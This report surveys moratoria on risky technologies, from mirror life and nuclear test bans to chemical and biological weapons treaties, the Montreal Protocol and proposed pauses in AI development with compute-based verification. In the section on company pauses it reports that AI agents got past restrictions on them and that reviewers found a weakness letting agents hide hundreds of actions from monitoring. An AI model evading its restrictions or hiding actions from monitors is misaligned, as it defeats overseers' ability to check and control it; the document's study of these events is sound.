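Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and uses mostly right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Chemists have been making individual mirror molecules for decades and hope to use them as medicines, because the body's enzymes are slow to break them down.

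The same property could make a living mirror cell dangerous. Immune systems recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules, and might miss a germ whose molecules were reversed. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence showed that they would be safe. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* describes their 299-page technical report and notes that several of the scientists had once regarded making such an organism as a long-term goal. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell but stopped.

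A mirror bacterium would have less food at first, since fewer of the nutrients around it would have the right shape. But some simple nutrients have no handedness, and the report suggested that a hardy strain might survive on these. Others are less certain. *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news report from kz24.news, mentions that British scientific advisers thought reversed molecules might help a bacterium escape the immune system but also interfere with some of the ways it infects cells. Researchers can test how immune cells respond to mirror molecules, but they can't test a complete mirror bacterium without creating the organism they fear.

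At meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, scientists largely agreed that nobody should build a self-replicating mirror cell, but they disagreed about how early to stop the research leading to one. A mirror ribosome, for instance, would let chemists manufacture long mirror proteins for use as drugs, but it is also one of the hardest parts of a mirror cell to make. Some scientists wanted to stop before making one, while others thought that would mean giving up useful medicines. Drexler had described the same difficulty in 1986, when he argued that biochemistry leads to assemblers in small steps that are each worth taking.

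As of late 2026, mirror life remains hypothetical. Glickstein (2026) suggests in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, published by the American research organisation RAND, that scientists might develop it in ten to thirty years. The headline of Ireland (2026), *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, repeats the view of the synthetic biologist John Glass, but the article warns that preventing mirror life is harder than one might think. Experts met again in Singapore on 28 September 2026, according to kz24.news. There is still no binding international ban, and RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* found no established way of deciding which research to restrict and which only to monitor.

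Another RAND study, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, predicts few reliable warning signs and warns that containment may become impossible as soon as somebody succeeds. It therefore recommends that the United States work with China, share research openly and agree on monitoring before anyone gets close. The Straits Times also calls for suppliers to screen orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. This could be a practical checkpoint, because someone building a mirror cell would need large quantities of unusual ingredients, at least until they could make their own.

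A mirror bacterium living in the wild would differ from a foraging replicator only in its chemistry. Freitas's proposed moratorium would probably not have covered it, because he left biological experiments to the guidelines that grew out of the Asilomar conference.

### Did it matter who asked?

Biologists who asked for a halt were mostly asking their own colleagues to stop, and often had to stop work themselves. Berg had already put off an experiment, Fouchier and Kawaoka signed their own pause, and Adamala gave up a line of research. In nanotechnology, Joy, Howard and ETC Group had no comparable work to give up. Freitas came closest to being an insider, but hardly anyone was doing the experiments he wanted to stop. Colvin, who ran a nanotechnology laboratory, asked for safety research instead of a halt.

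Insiders are well placed to call for a halt because they know which experiment is dangerous and can ask to stop that one alone. Berg thought the public trusted the scientists in 1974 because they had raised the problem themselves and had something to lose. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only six cases comparable to AI. It concluded that self-governance is more likely in small fields, when respected scientists and gatekeepers such as journals support it, and when the government seems likely to step in otherwise.

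But insiders can also exclude people who would bear the risk. Science for the People, an activist group, wrote to the Asilomar meeting that molecular biologists could not regulate the work wisely by themselves, and the organisers held no formal discussion of the letter. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that the meeting's real legacy is this approach to self-regulation, not its particular rules. Scientists who pause their own research usually expect to decide when the pause ends, as the flu researchers did.

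He Jiankui's case shows how little appeals from insiders can do on their own. CRISPR's inventors had asked for restraint, and he had attended meetings with some of them. But he had his own companies and was on unpaid leave from his university, so they could not stop him by withholding a grant. Rebrikov heard much the same appeals, but he needed his government's permission and did not get it. The norm still has value despite He's defection, since no other scientist is known to have produced an edited child. With mirror life, however, a single defection might cause the disaster.

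The American funding pause suggests that control over money matters more than whether the people asking for a pause do the research themselves. Many of its strongest advocates, such as Lipsitch, did not make dangerous viruses, yet the pause stopped work because NIH was paying for it. The effect of funding is hard to separate from the size of the request, because the biologists nearly always asked for less than Joy or Howard did. Berg's letter would probably have failed if it had demanded an end to molecular biology.

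In 2003, American agencies could have used the same method on part of nanotechnology by refusing new grants to any laboratory that made loose nanoparticles without agreed safety rules. This was close to what ETC Group wanted by then. It would have affected most university chemists, but not companies like Nanophase. The agencies had almost no grants for molecular manufacturing to withhold.

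## When have governments agreed to stop, and did the agreements hold?

A funding agency can stop a laboratory's work by withholding its grant, but governments seldom pay for each other's research. To stop work in another country, they have had to use treaties, threats, trade or simple promises. Governments first tried to do this less than a year after the bombing of Hiroshima.

### The Baruch Plan

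In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for controlling atomic energy to a new United Nations commission. In *The Baruch Plan*, Baruch (1946) argued that nobody would trust a treaty that merely outlawed the bomb, and asked for "an international law with teeth in it".

Under Baruch's plan, an International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, starting with uranium and thorium ore. Countries could still run research reactors and make radioactive tracers for medicine under licence. Baruch admitted that the line between dangerous and harmless work was not "hard and fast", and he wanted it revised as knowledge changed.

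Ownership by the Authority would have made inspection much easier, because any nuclear-fuel plant it did not run would have been a breach, whatever the plant's purpose. Applied to nanotechnology, the same rule would remove the need to tell a peaceful assembler from a forbidden one, but inspectors would have no rare ore to trace from the mine to a hidden assembler.

Baruch wanted the treaty to fix penalties in advance for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants. He estimated that a country could build a bomb within twelve months of seizing a plant, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. That left little time for debate, so he proposed barring the five great powers from using their UN Security Council vetoes to protect a violator. Delegates applauded the speech, but in private many called the veto clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*.

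The Soviet Union also objected that the United States would keep its bombs until the control system was working, while foreign managers took over Soviet mines and plants. According to a telegram from Walter Bedell Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko instead proposed a treaty to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones. That would have required the Americans to disarm before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb.

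The commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none on 30 December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reported that Gromyko was expected to oppose it in the Security Council. The plan never took effect, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

The Baruch Plan might have failed even without the quarrel over the veto. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. Even without a veto, other countries would have had to risk a war to punish the Soviet Union if it had seized a plant. Howard's draft ban on nanotechnology left the veto in place, but removing it would not have solved this problem either.

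### Nuclear tests

In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to consider a halt to nuclear tests, which meant working out whether outsiders could detect a test. According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), they concluded that an explosion in the air gives off sound, radio waves and radioactive debris, and that the sound of one in the sea travels a long way through the water. A deep underground explosion may release no debris, so outsiders would have to recognise it from its seismic waves.

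The only method the scientists accepted for telling an explosion from an earthquake was to check which way the ground first moved. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the ground should first move up at every distant station, whereas in an earthquake it first moves down at some of them. Western experts pointed out that station staff could reverse the recorded direction by switching a few wires, so they did not want the host country to run the stations alone.

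The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 while they negotiated a treaty. The rule was clear, but they had agreed on no inspectors or penalties, and Eisenhower had at first offered to stop for only a year. France, which had not agreed to stop, tested its first bomb in February 1960. On 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union resumed testing. The United States followed with underground tests within weeks but waited until the next spring to test in the atmosphere. Burr and Montford count more than 200 tests by the two countries in 1961 and 1962 in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003).

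The Soviet Union resumed testing openly, so better detection would not have saved the moratorium. The only penalty it faced was that the United States would test too, and military leaders in both countries already wanted to resume.

Detection mattered more in the treaty negotiations. The Americans at one time wanted twenty inspections a year on Soviet territory, which they thought would cover a fifth of the seismic events that nobody could identify. The Soviet Union would accept no more than three, or about 3 per cent. If a country secretly carried out ten tests, and each had that chance of attracting an inspection, the chances of catching at least one would be

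1 − 0.80¹⁰ ≈ 89 per cent with twenty inspections, and

1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26 per cent with three.

The Americans had overestimated the number of suspicious events. In 1959 an Air Force seismologist, Carl Romney, told Congress that the Soviet Union and China would have 100 to 500 earthquakes a year that nobody could distinguish from a five-kiloton explosion. Richards and Zavales put the true number at about zero. Three inspections might have been plenty for tests of that size, although smaller tests would have remained a problem. Khrushchev had another reason to refuse inspectors. He wrote in his memoirs that "they would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Coe and Vaynman found the same fear in Iraq.

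Negotiators also considered banning only underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75, which American experts took to mean about 20 kilotons. Later measurements linked a test's magnitude, *m*, to its yield in kilotons, *Y*, by formulas that differed from place to place:

Nevada: *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y*, so 4.75 means about 10 kilotons.

Eastern Kazakhstan: *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*, so 4.75 means about 2.5 kilotons.

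The same limit would have let the United States test weapons four times as powerful as those the Soviet Union could test at its main underground site. If the people who set a precise limit do not yet understand the technology, the limit can be unfair or mean something quite different from what they intended. A size limit for replicators set in 2000 would have carried the same risk.

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up trying to ban underground nuclear tests and signed a treaty banning explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each could monitor the others from outside their territory with aircraft, listening stations and, before long, satellites. The treaty set no penalty for violations, and any member could leave on three months' notice and resume testing.

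None of the three is known to have deliberately tested in the forbidden places again. France and China did not sign and kept testing in the air for years. Some underground explosions leaked radioactive gas and particles across borders, which the treaty also prohibited. The National Security Archive (2013) found that both superpowers escaped public criticism over these possible breaches.

This treaty probably outlasted the moratorium partly because it demanded much less. Detection from outside cannot fully explain the difference, since outsiders could have detected an atmospheric test just as easily in 1961. In the three decades after the treaty, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the superpowers' arms race.

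### The test ban in 2026

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions, however small. It has 188 signatories but is still not in force, because it lacks ratification from nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it, including the United States, China and Russia, which revoked its ratification in 2023. Countries with nuclear weapons have mostly relied on voluntary moratoria instead, and only North Korea has openly tested a weapon this century.

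The treaty's monitoring stations are already working. According to *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026), they can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb. The stations detected all six North Korean nuclear tests.

In February 2026 American officials accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. They put its size at 10 tons, about a fiftieth of the smallest explosion the stations can reliably detect, according to the Arms Control Association's *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don’t Make a Right*. They also said China had muffled the explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, a method an American physicist described in 1959. China called the accusation "outright lies". The stations recorded two very small seismic events twelve seconds apart, but Floyd said nothing they detected looked like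 a nuclear test.

An unproven suspicion may end a halt in nuclear testing that has lasted since the 1990s. An inspection might settle the question, but the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force. The United States and China could each bring that closer by ratifying it. President Trump had ordered a return to testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. Reuters' *State Dept* (2026) reported in March that officials had not decided what a testing programme would look like. Comănescu's *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* (2026) reported that in mid-November a Russian diplomat urged the nuclear powers to keep their moratoria and warned that Russia would respond to any test.

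A ban on foraging replicators would have had a similar weakness, because Freitas's satellites could not have detected an experiment in a sealed laboratory.

### Germs without inspectors, chemicals with them

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins unless the types and quantities have a peaceful justification. Whether a flask of anthrax is legal may therefore depend on whether it is meant for vaccines or weapons. The convention provides no inspectors. A country that suspects a breach can complain to the Security Council, where the accused country may have a veto.

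The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and then expanded its weapons programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The United States accused the Soviet Union of breaching the convention the following year, but the programme continued. Western governments learned its scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of its institutes, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths.

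Inspectors might have found the programme much earlier. In January 1991 British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites and left convinced that the work was offensive, although their hosts had tried to hide the evidence. But Pasechnik's information had guided them, and ordinary inspectors would have known less about where to look.

Governments spent years negotiating a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that would have added declarations, routine visits and investigations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the protocol, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would endanger commercial and defence secrets. The United States remained a party to the convention.

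The Biological Weapons Convention now has 189 members but still no independent inspectors, as Prior (2026) noted in November in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*. The American government still accuses Russia and North Korea of having offensive programmes, which both deny. Russia became the first country to use the formal complaint procedure in 2022, when it accused the United States and Ukraine of running weapons laboratories. The Security Council rejected its request for an inquiry.

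The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, also defines forbidden chemicals by their purpose, but negotiators added lists and quantities that inspectors could use. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make some inks and mustard gas. A plant that makes more than a tonne in a year must declare it, and one that makes more than ten tonnes can expect inspections. A member can also demand a challenge inspection almost anywhere in another member's territory.

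The OPCW, an organisation in The Hague, runs the inspections. By July 2023, eleven years after the final deadline, members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes, under its supervision. No other treaty has eliminated so large a declared arsenal of weapons of mass destruction.

Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) could not guarantee that every country had declared all its chemical weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals but kept some of its programme. International investigators blamed its forces for later attacks with sarin and chlorine, and in 2021 the other members suspended its voting rights, a small penalty for a government fighting for survival. After Bashar al-Assad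 fell in December 2024, a new Syrian government promised to cooperate, and the OPCW then said there might be more than a hundred sites to examine.

Russia declared its chemical weapons stockpile destroyed in 2017. The British government says Russian agents attacked a former spy in England with the nerve agent Novichok a year later. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026) reported that Britain had imposed sanctions in July on seven scientists and two laboratories over that attack and the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Russia denies responsibility. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have had the right to demand a challenge inspection since 1997, but none is known to have done so. They may fear a diplomatic quarrel, or a search that finds nothing and seems to clear the suspect.

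The chemical convention clearly achieved more, but inspections were not the only reason. Armies usually need tonnes of a chemical weapon, whereas a country can keep a few vials of germs and grow more when needed. By the 1990s the United States and Russia also had old chemical stockpiles that were dangerous to store and of little military use. A replicator would be more like a germ than a chemical, because a country could hide a sample and later multiply it into an arsenal.

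### Sterile seeds, geoengineering and cloning

Several international halts on civil technologies have had no inspectors or penalties. In 1998 the US Department of Agriculture and the company Delta and Pine Land obtained a patent on a way of making crops whose seeds would not grow, so farmers could not save them to plant the next year. The campaign group RAFI called it "Terminator" technology. The group later renamed itself ETC Group and asked for a moratorium on nanomaterials.

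In May 2000 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity recommended that countries not approve field tests of such seeds until scientific data justified them. They also recommended that commercial sales wait for further assessments, including assessments of the effects on small farmers. The recommendation was fairly clear, and a regulator could enforce it by refusing an application. But it was not binding, and the United States has never joined the convention.

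No company has sold sterile seeds of this kind, and members reaffirmed the decision in 2006. India and Brazil also passed laws against them. However, after farmers and charities protested, the agricultural company Monsanto had already promised in October 1999 not to sell them. Nobody had shown that the system worked reliably in a field, and seed companies could still protect their sales with patents, contracts and hybrids, so they gave up less than it seemed. ETC's campaigners had some reason to think the method might work again, but in 2002 nanoparticles were already selling well and no large producer had offered to stop.

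The same convention addressed geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, in October 2010. Its members agreed that no geoengineering that might affect biodiversity should take place until there was an adequate scientific basis for it and someone had considered the risks. They exempted small studies in controlled settings. Again they set no penalty, and they did not say how small a study had to be to qualify.

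In July 2012 a company working with a Haida village in western Canada spread about 100 tonnes of iron compounds in the Pacific to feed plankton, which it hoped would absorb carbon dioxide and support salmon. Satellites showed a large bloom of plankton that summer. The experiment was already over when the press learned of it in October, and Canadian officials later searched the company's offices. Since 2022 an American start-up called Make Sunsets has released balloons of sulphur dioxide to reflect sunlight, and sold credits to pay for them. Mexico announced a ban after a launch on its territory. The amounts were too small to affect the climate, and no government determined to cool the planet has yet tested the halt.

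Governments failed to agree on a binding treaty against human cloning, even though almost all of them opposed cloning to produce a child. France and Germany proposed a treaty against that practice in 2001, but the United States, Costa Rica and others wanted it to cover cloned embryos for medical research as well. Britain and several other countries refused because they permitted that research. In November 2003 a UN committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the matter for two years.

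Governments eventually settled for a declaration. In March 2005 the UN General Assembly called on countries to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life", a phrase that supporters and opponents could read differently. The vote was 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions, so fewer than half of the UN's 191 members supported the declaration. Britain immediately said that the declaration was not binding and that British research would continue. Scientists in Oregon obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013.

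Nobody is known to have produced a cloned child, but national laws, the high failure rate in animals and a lack of demand explain this better than the declaration does. Nearly all governments wanted a treaty, but they failed to agree on one because they tried to extend it to research on which they disagreed. A treaty against foraging replicators could have failed in the same way if Joy or Howard had insisted on including the rest of nanotechnology.

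### Europe's halt on new GM crops

The European Union stopped approving new genetically modified crops after October 1998, and it enforced this halt without asking other countries to sign an agreement. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg, which together had enough votes to block approvals, said they would do so until the EU had rules for labelling the crops and tracing them from farm to shop. Crops approved earlier could stay on the market, so a list of permitted varieties determined which ones could be sold.

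Customs officials could detect an unapproved variety by testing a shipment for altered DNA, and exporters whose shipments failed lost the sale. American officials said the halt cost their maize growers about $300 million a year. The same rules had a stronger effect in 2006, after traces of an unapproved experimental variety turned up in American rice. The EU demanded tests on every shipment of long-grain rice, and sales collapsed. The variety's developer, Bayer, later agreed to pay American farmers up to $750 million.

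The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003. The EU replied that no moratorium existed, although its own officials had used the word. New rules on labelling and tracing took effect in April 2004, and the EU approved a variety of sweetcorn the following month. The condition for ending the halt was clear enough for governments to meet it, though some kept voting against approvals.

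While the WTO panel was finishing its work, Hughes expected it to rule that the EU could not restrict GM crops without proof that they were unsafe. He thought this would make it equally hard to restrict nanomaterials. The ruling of September 2006 was narrower. The panel found that the EU had delayed its decisions without good reason, and that six countries had banned approved crops without a proper risk assessment. It did not rule on whether the crops were safe or require the EU to approve them.

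WTO rules also let a government restrict food provisionally when the evidence is insufficient, provided it looks for more evidence and reviews the measure within a reasonable time. A moratorium on nanoparticles in food could therefore have had a fair chance of surviving a challenge if the government had announced it openly, paid for toxicology studies and set a review date. ETC later said that work could resume once governments had adopted safety rules, which was closer to such a moratorium than an unexplained refusal to decide.

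Europe has never grown GM crops on a large scale. Since 2015, EU countries have been able to ban planting them on their territory, and more than half have done so for all or part of it. The EU still imports a lot of GM soya because its farmers depend on it for animal feed. In December 2025, negotiators provisionally agreed to exempt many gene-edited plants from most of the GM rules.

### The Montreal Protocol

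Members of the 1987 Montreal Protocol used trade to bring other countries into the agreement. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals found in refrigerators and spray cans, were damaging the ozone layer, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light. Members first agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They later agreed to phase them out completely, by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in poorer ones.

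The agreement banned imports of CFCs from countries outside it from 1990, and exports to them from 1993. Members also restricted imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. An invented example shows why this mattered. Suppose a country saves $2 million a year by continuing to use CFCs but earns $10 million from exporting refrigerators. If members make up a fraction *s* of its export market, staying out costs it $10 million × *s*, so it does better to join when

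*s* > 2/10, or 20 per cent.

The threat of trade sanctions is too weak when too few countries have joined a treaty, so it helped that the United States and the European Community joined the Montreal Protocol at the start. Consistent with Barrett's account of trade sanctions, each new member made it more costly for the others to stay out. Poorer countries also had ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help them pay for it. Every UN member had joined by 2009.

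Members of the Montreal Protocol detect breaches by comparing countries' reports of production and trade, and scientists can check those reports by measuring the chemicals in the air. In 2018, scientists found that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Measurements from South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China, where factories had been using it to make insulating foam. Chinese officials inspected factories and destroyed illegal stocks, and emissions soon fell. The breach took several years to find, but the ozone layer changes slowly enough that the delay was tolerable.

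Members of the Montreal Protocol have now phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls. The phase-out had advantages that few other halts have shared, because a small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell replacements. The evidence was strong but incomplete when the agreement was signed in September 1987. Scientists had reported the Antarctic ozone hole two years earlier, but the measurements that convinced most of them that CFCs were to blame came in around the time of the signing.

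In 2003, nanomaterials had some of the same advantages, including few large producers and, at least for sunscreen, an obvious substitute. But nobody had found damage comparable to the ozone hole, and no large company expected to profit from a halt.

Trade limits would have been much less useful against molecular manufacturing. They might have discouraged a country from starting a programme, but no assemblers or products were on sale for customs officials to stop. A country that succeeded could have used its nanofactories to make much of what the others refused to sell it.

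## Could a pause in AI development be enforced?

Drexler discussed artificial intelligence in the same chapter as assemblers, and Joy feared intelligent robots as well as replicators. Unlike assemblers, advanced AI systems exist, and the companies that build them have stopped some of their own work for short periods. In debates about AI, people usually call a moratorium a pause.

### From an open letter to a bill in Congress

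In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American charity, used an open letter to ask every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then the newest model from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The institute called for a public and verifiable pause, and for a government moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but no major laboratory stopped. Elon Musk, one of the signatories, launched his own AI company that July. The letter included no penalty for continuing and no way to tell whether an unfinished model would turn out more powerful than GPT-4.

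A shorter statement in October 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all intellectual tasks. The prohibition would last until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that the work would be safe. This was a conditional moratorium, but the statement did not specify how to test whether the conditions had been met or who would decide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of signatories in the tens of thousands.

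In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made a similar call in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing for slowing progress enough for safety work to keep up. He outlined a possible law in a second essay on 30 November. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), the law would let the government block models that independent testers found unsafe. It might also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop the next one. Amodei still called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. Drexler had objected to local suppression of assembler research for the same reason.

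Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reported that in September Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until new federal safety rules were in place. Its penalties were heavier than any that nanotechnology campaigners had proposed. The government could break up companies that disobeyed, and their executives could go to prison for decades.

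The bill's definition of superintelligence covers AI that exceeds the human brain in most functions or could threaten humanity. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that regulators would have to decide when improvements across many abilities had gone too far. Sanders repeated his call in the Senate on 2 December and plans to reintroduce the bill in January.

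### What the companies stopped

OpenAI paused training twice within three months in 2026, both times after its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had got past the restrictions on them. On 18 August the company announced that it had stopped some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks. It delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was also moving resources to safety.

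In September OpenAI stopped all training of its most capable models. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, a Norwegian report, said that OpenAI would not resume until it was confident of its additional safeguards, and that it expected to need further pauses. Training restarted on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began, according to a company statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, which puts the start of the pause at 20 September.

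OpenAI set the condition for resuming and decided for itself that it had met that condition. Two outside groups, the AI evaluation nonprofit METR and the safety group Redwood Research, had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the two groups had not verified the repairs.

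Anthropic had promised to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that promise in February 2026, when it rewrote its safety policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In August it nevertheless said it had suspended some riskier kinds of training for several weeks. *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026) reports that by the end of November Anthropic had also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and that it promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on its successors.

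Amodei wants the law to require a waiting period at least four times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted on its own. This makes sense if companies are in the race out of fear described earlier. A company that waits 90 days alone may lose customers to its rivals, but it would lose little if they all waited, as the molecular biologists did in 1974. On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a similar case for shared standards, so that more cautious developers would not fall behind. But the companies are also racing for a prize, and a shared rule would need penalties to restrain a company that thought it could win.

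On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord in which they promised internal controls and outside auditors. President Trump called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it, and it does not require any company to pause AI development.

### Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, the American and Chinese governments set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents, but they have not agreed to limit AI development. Both governments described the dialogue as a way to exchange views on risks and benefits, in official announcements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay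 clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not take major military actions by itself, and Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) adds that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control. Like a promise not to wreck satellites, this rule restricts an act and leaves both countries free to develop whatever they like. It would also be hard to verify, because an outsider watching a missile launch cannot tell whether a person or a program chose the target.

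At a summit of Pacific leaders the same day, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, as quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Bessent also said that Washington would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. The same control over chips could help enforce a treaty, but the United States is now using it to stay ahead.

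### Something to count

Training a large AI model takes so many calculations that a company needs thousands of specialised chips to finish in a reasonable time. The chips are expensive and use a lot of electricity, and one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes most of them. Governments could trace new chips from the factory and look for older ones through sales records, power use and informers. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies probably already know where the largest data centres are.

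A laboratory working towards molecular assemblers would have used common chemicals, so there would have been nothing distinctive to count. AI data centres are closer to uranium enrichment plants, because there are few large ones and outsiders can find them but cannot easily see what they are being used for.

### A draft agreement on superintelligence

The most detailed plan for using this advantage comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned for years that superintelligence could kill everyone. Their draft treaty, published in November 2025, defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not safely test for that ability, so the draft limits computation instead.

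| Computation used for training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Anyone may proceed without approval. |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing, and developers may use only techniques on an approved list. |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | The treaty forbids it, apart from exemptions for uses such as medicine. |
| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | The treaty forbids it. |

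These limits are lower than the amounts of computation companies were already using to train models. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using those models but could not train them much further.

The second part of the draft concerns the chips. Its unit is the H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia that can perform about 989 trillion operations a second. Anyone with computing power greater than that of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a declared site open to inspection. The limit on chips supports the limit on training, because 16 H100s running at full speed would take

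10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or two years,

to reach the forbidden level. At half speed, which is more realistic, they would take four.

Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters, then update the register every 90 days. They would give two weeks' notice before moving chips and count broken chips as working until inspectors had watched them being destroyed. A large undeclared cluster would be a breach regardless of how its owner used it, much like a nuclear-fuel plant outside the Authority's control under the Baruch Plan.

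The draft also restricts research. It cites an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. If that continued, the amount needed would fall a hundredfold in a little over four years (3⁴·² ≈ 100). A model that once took 10²⁴ FLOP would take only 10²², and anyone could train it without approval. Some advances come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, saved about two years' worth of computation on its own. Governments would therefore have to stop research into more capable general systems as well as large training runs, while still allowing narrower products such as self-driving cars.

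Penalties would start with diplomatic pressure, visa bans and economic sanctions. If those failed, countries could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt a project. The chips would be kept in known places partly so that they would be easier to disable. The restrictions would end when the danger had passed, perhaps after decades. The draft suggests several signs of this, including a record of solving safety problems over many years, but leaves the exact test to governments.

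The United States and China would run the agreement through a council that makes its main decisions by consensus. The council would approve challenge inspections, so either country might be able to block an inspection of itself. Howard's proposed ban on nanotechnology had the same weakness because it relied on the Security Council. But both governments would keep using their own spies and satellites, and each would have inspectors at the other's declared sites.

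### Research on eight chips

Large training runs are much easier to find than the experiments that lead to better methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the new techniques used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of these techniques with less computing power than that of eight H100s, which is half the amount the draft treaty would require anyone to declare. Scher calls such small clusters "effectively undetectable".

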